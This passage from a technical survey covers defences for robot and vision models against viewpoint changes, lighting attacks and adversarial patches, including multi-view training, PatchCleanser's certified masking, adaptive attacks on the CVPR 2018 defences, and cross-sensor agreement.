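Another approach is to create more training views. Gottam, Rueckert and Dave (2026), in *InfiNoVA*, filmed each demonstration with five cameras, reconstructed the scene in 3D and rendered it from many other positions. Without the extra views, a real robot arm succeeded in 65.3% of attempts from its usual viewpoint but only 7.5% from random ones. Adding them raised success from random viewpoints to 40.5%. On one of the four tasks, training on footage from the five real cameras gave a 24% success rate, compared with 40%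 for the rendered views.

Views made by VISTA, an image generator that works from a single picture, gave no improvement on average. VISTA sometimes removed a cube or added objects from another task, but the training data still paired the altered picture with the original movement. Gottam and colleagues conclude that extra views help only if they show the contents of the scene correctly.

Some of the benefit extends beyond the trained range. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) trained a simulated robot on camera turns of up to 20°. Within that range, its method and standard training both succeeded about 70% of the time. At 28°, its method succeeded 32.9% of the time and standard training 20.6%. For robots that navigate through buildings, *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025) reports a rise from 36.3% to 47.5% at a camera position outside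 the trained range, and 50.2% when the range included that position.

### Why light is harder to defend against

Varying the light during training, the obvious remedy, did not stop Madan's networks from making many errors when a search changed the lighting within the same range. Measuring how much such training helps would require comparing these networks with others trained under constant light.

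Changes to the camera can prevent some attacks. A global shutter records every row at once, so a flickering lamp can't produce stripes, although it may still make some frames brighter than others. Switching off HDR avoids merging mismatched exposures, but the camera loses detail in very bright or dark areas, and Domeke's flashing lamp also affected a camera without HDR. These benefits are expected from how cameras work, and there is little measured evidence of how much such changes reduce a model's errors.

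### Hiding a patch with masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) protects a classifier by covering parts of the picture with blank squares. The squares overlap so that at least one completely hides any patch of the assumed size, wherever an attacker puts it.

The program classifies the picture once with each mask and accepts the label if it is always the same. If it isn't, the program takes each masked picture that gave a minority label and classifies it again with each possible second mask in turn. It accepts the minority label if that label never changes, and otherwise uses the majority label.

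Suppose the classifier labels a clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. When the first mask hides the patch, the label is correct and stays correct whatever second mask the program adds. The label may be wrong if the first mask leaves the patch visible, but adding the mask that hides the patch corrects the label. The program therefore rejects every wrong minority label, and if the majority label is wrong, it accepts the correct minority label instead.

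This proof, called the certificate, holds for any pattern inside the patch, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the proof works, so it is a lower bound on accuracy under attack (*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, 2023). On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the picture.

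Xiang and colleagues say the clean accuracy is similar to that of leading undefended classifiers, which they put at 80% to 90%. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55%. The lack of a guarantee for more than a third of the pictures is a larger limitation than the loss of clean accuracy. The program also cannot certify a new picture on the road, because checking the proof requires the correct label.

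The guarantee also depends on the patch size. For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed s pixels apart, *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the necessary mask width as

$$m \geq p + s - 1$$

In a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch covering 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide. Six mask positions in each direction require a spacing of s = 33 pixels and a mask width of m = 64 pixels, so each of the 36 masks hides about 8% of the picture. If the patch is twice as wide, each mask must hide about 16%, and is more likely to cover too much of the object for the classifier to recognize it. Using more masks allows each one to be smaller but takes more computation.

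A patch on a road sign can cover more than 2% of the picture. A 10-inch square patch, the smaller size in the *REAP* tests, covers nearly 8% of a picture cropped tightly around a 36-inch stop sign. The same patch might cover far less than 2% of a full street scene, but then a detector has to find the sign, and PatchCleanser's proof applies to a single label for the whole picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification to classifiers that list several objects in a picture. PatchCleanser's proof also assumes that every pixel outside the patch stays the same, but a bright sticker can make a real camera change its exposure, which alters the rest of the picture.

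### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence without a proof may stop old attacks only because nobody designed them to defeat it. For example, if a program blurs every picture before classifying it, patterns made for the original classifier may stop working. But an attacker who knows about the blur can search for patterns that still fool the classifier after blurring.

Two defences presented at the CVPR conference in 2018 failed this kind of test. One used a network to clean each picture before classification. Athalye, whose group had made the printed turtle, and Carlini attacked the cleaning network and the classifier together. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) reports that they reduced the accuracy of both defended models to 0%. The attacks used image files, but the same reasoning applies to printed patterns.

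A network trained on viewpoints where it had failed may now handle those but still fail on others nearby, so a fair test has to search for bad viewpoints again after training. PatchCleanser doesn't need such a test for patches that meet its assumptions, because its proof covers every pattern they could carry. An attacker can still violate those assumptions, for example by using a larger patch.

### Agreement across frames, views and sensors

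A system can also compare several observations before acting. If each of three cameras has a 20% chance of error and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 10.4\%$$

If the cameras always fail together, the chance stays at 20%. Cameras at different angles are more likely to fail together if the object is upside down for all of them or if they all use the same model.

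Checking for agreement over time has a similar limit. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes a digital attack that alters only a few frames but makes a tracker lose an object for much longer. The survey also lists the fragility of systems that combine several sensors among the field's overlooked problems. A second kind of sensor is most useful when the attack doesn't affect it, as when a printed pattern changes an object's colour but not the shape that lidar measures.

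### Which changes does each remedy cover?

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training on difficult viewpoints | Turned objects and moved cameras, mostly within the trained range | Patches and changes of light |
| AnyCamVLA and CamVLA | A robot's camera that has moved | Objects that have themselves turned over |
| Varied light in training | Some changes of light | Lighting found by a search, patches and poses |
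| PatchCleanser | One patch up to the assumed size | Turned objects and shadows larger than the mask |
| Agreement across observations | Brief errors, or errors in one view or sensor | Errors that affect all the observations |

Protecting a model against one kind of change can make it worse at handling another. Ruan and colleagues tested the smaller LLaVA model with TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained to resist small pixel changes. The share of correct descriptions fell by 2.2 points on ordinary photographs and by 10.3 points on real photographs of unusual poses.

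The remedies can also depend on one another. PatchCleanser can certify a picture only if the classifier labels it correctly without a patch, so it cannot certify a picture of an overturned bus that the classifier mistakes for something else. Pose training might therefore increase the number of pictures that PatchCleanser can certify. Testing this would require putting patches on turned objects, but most studies change only one thing at a time.
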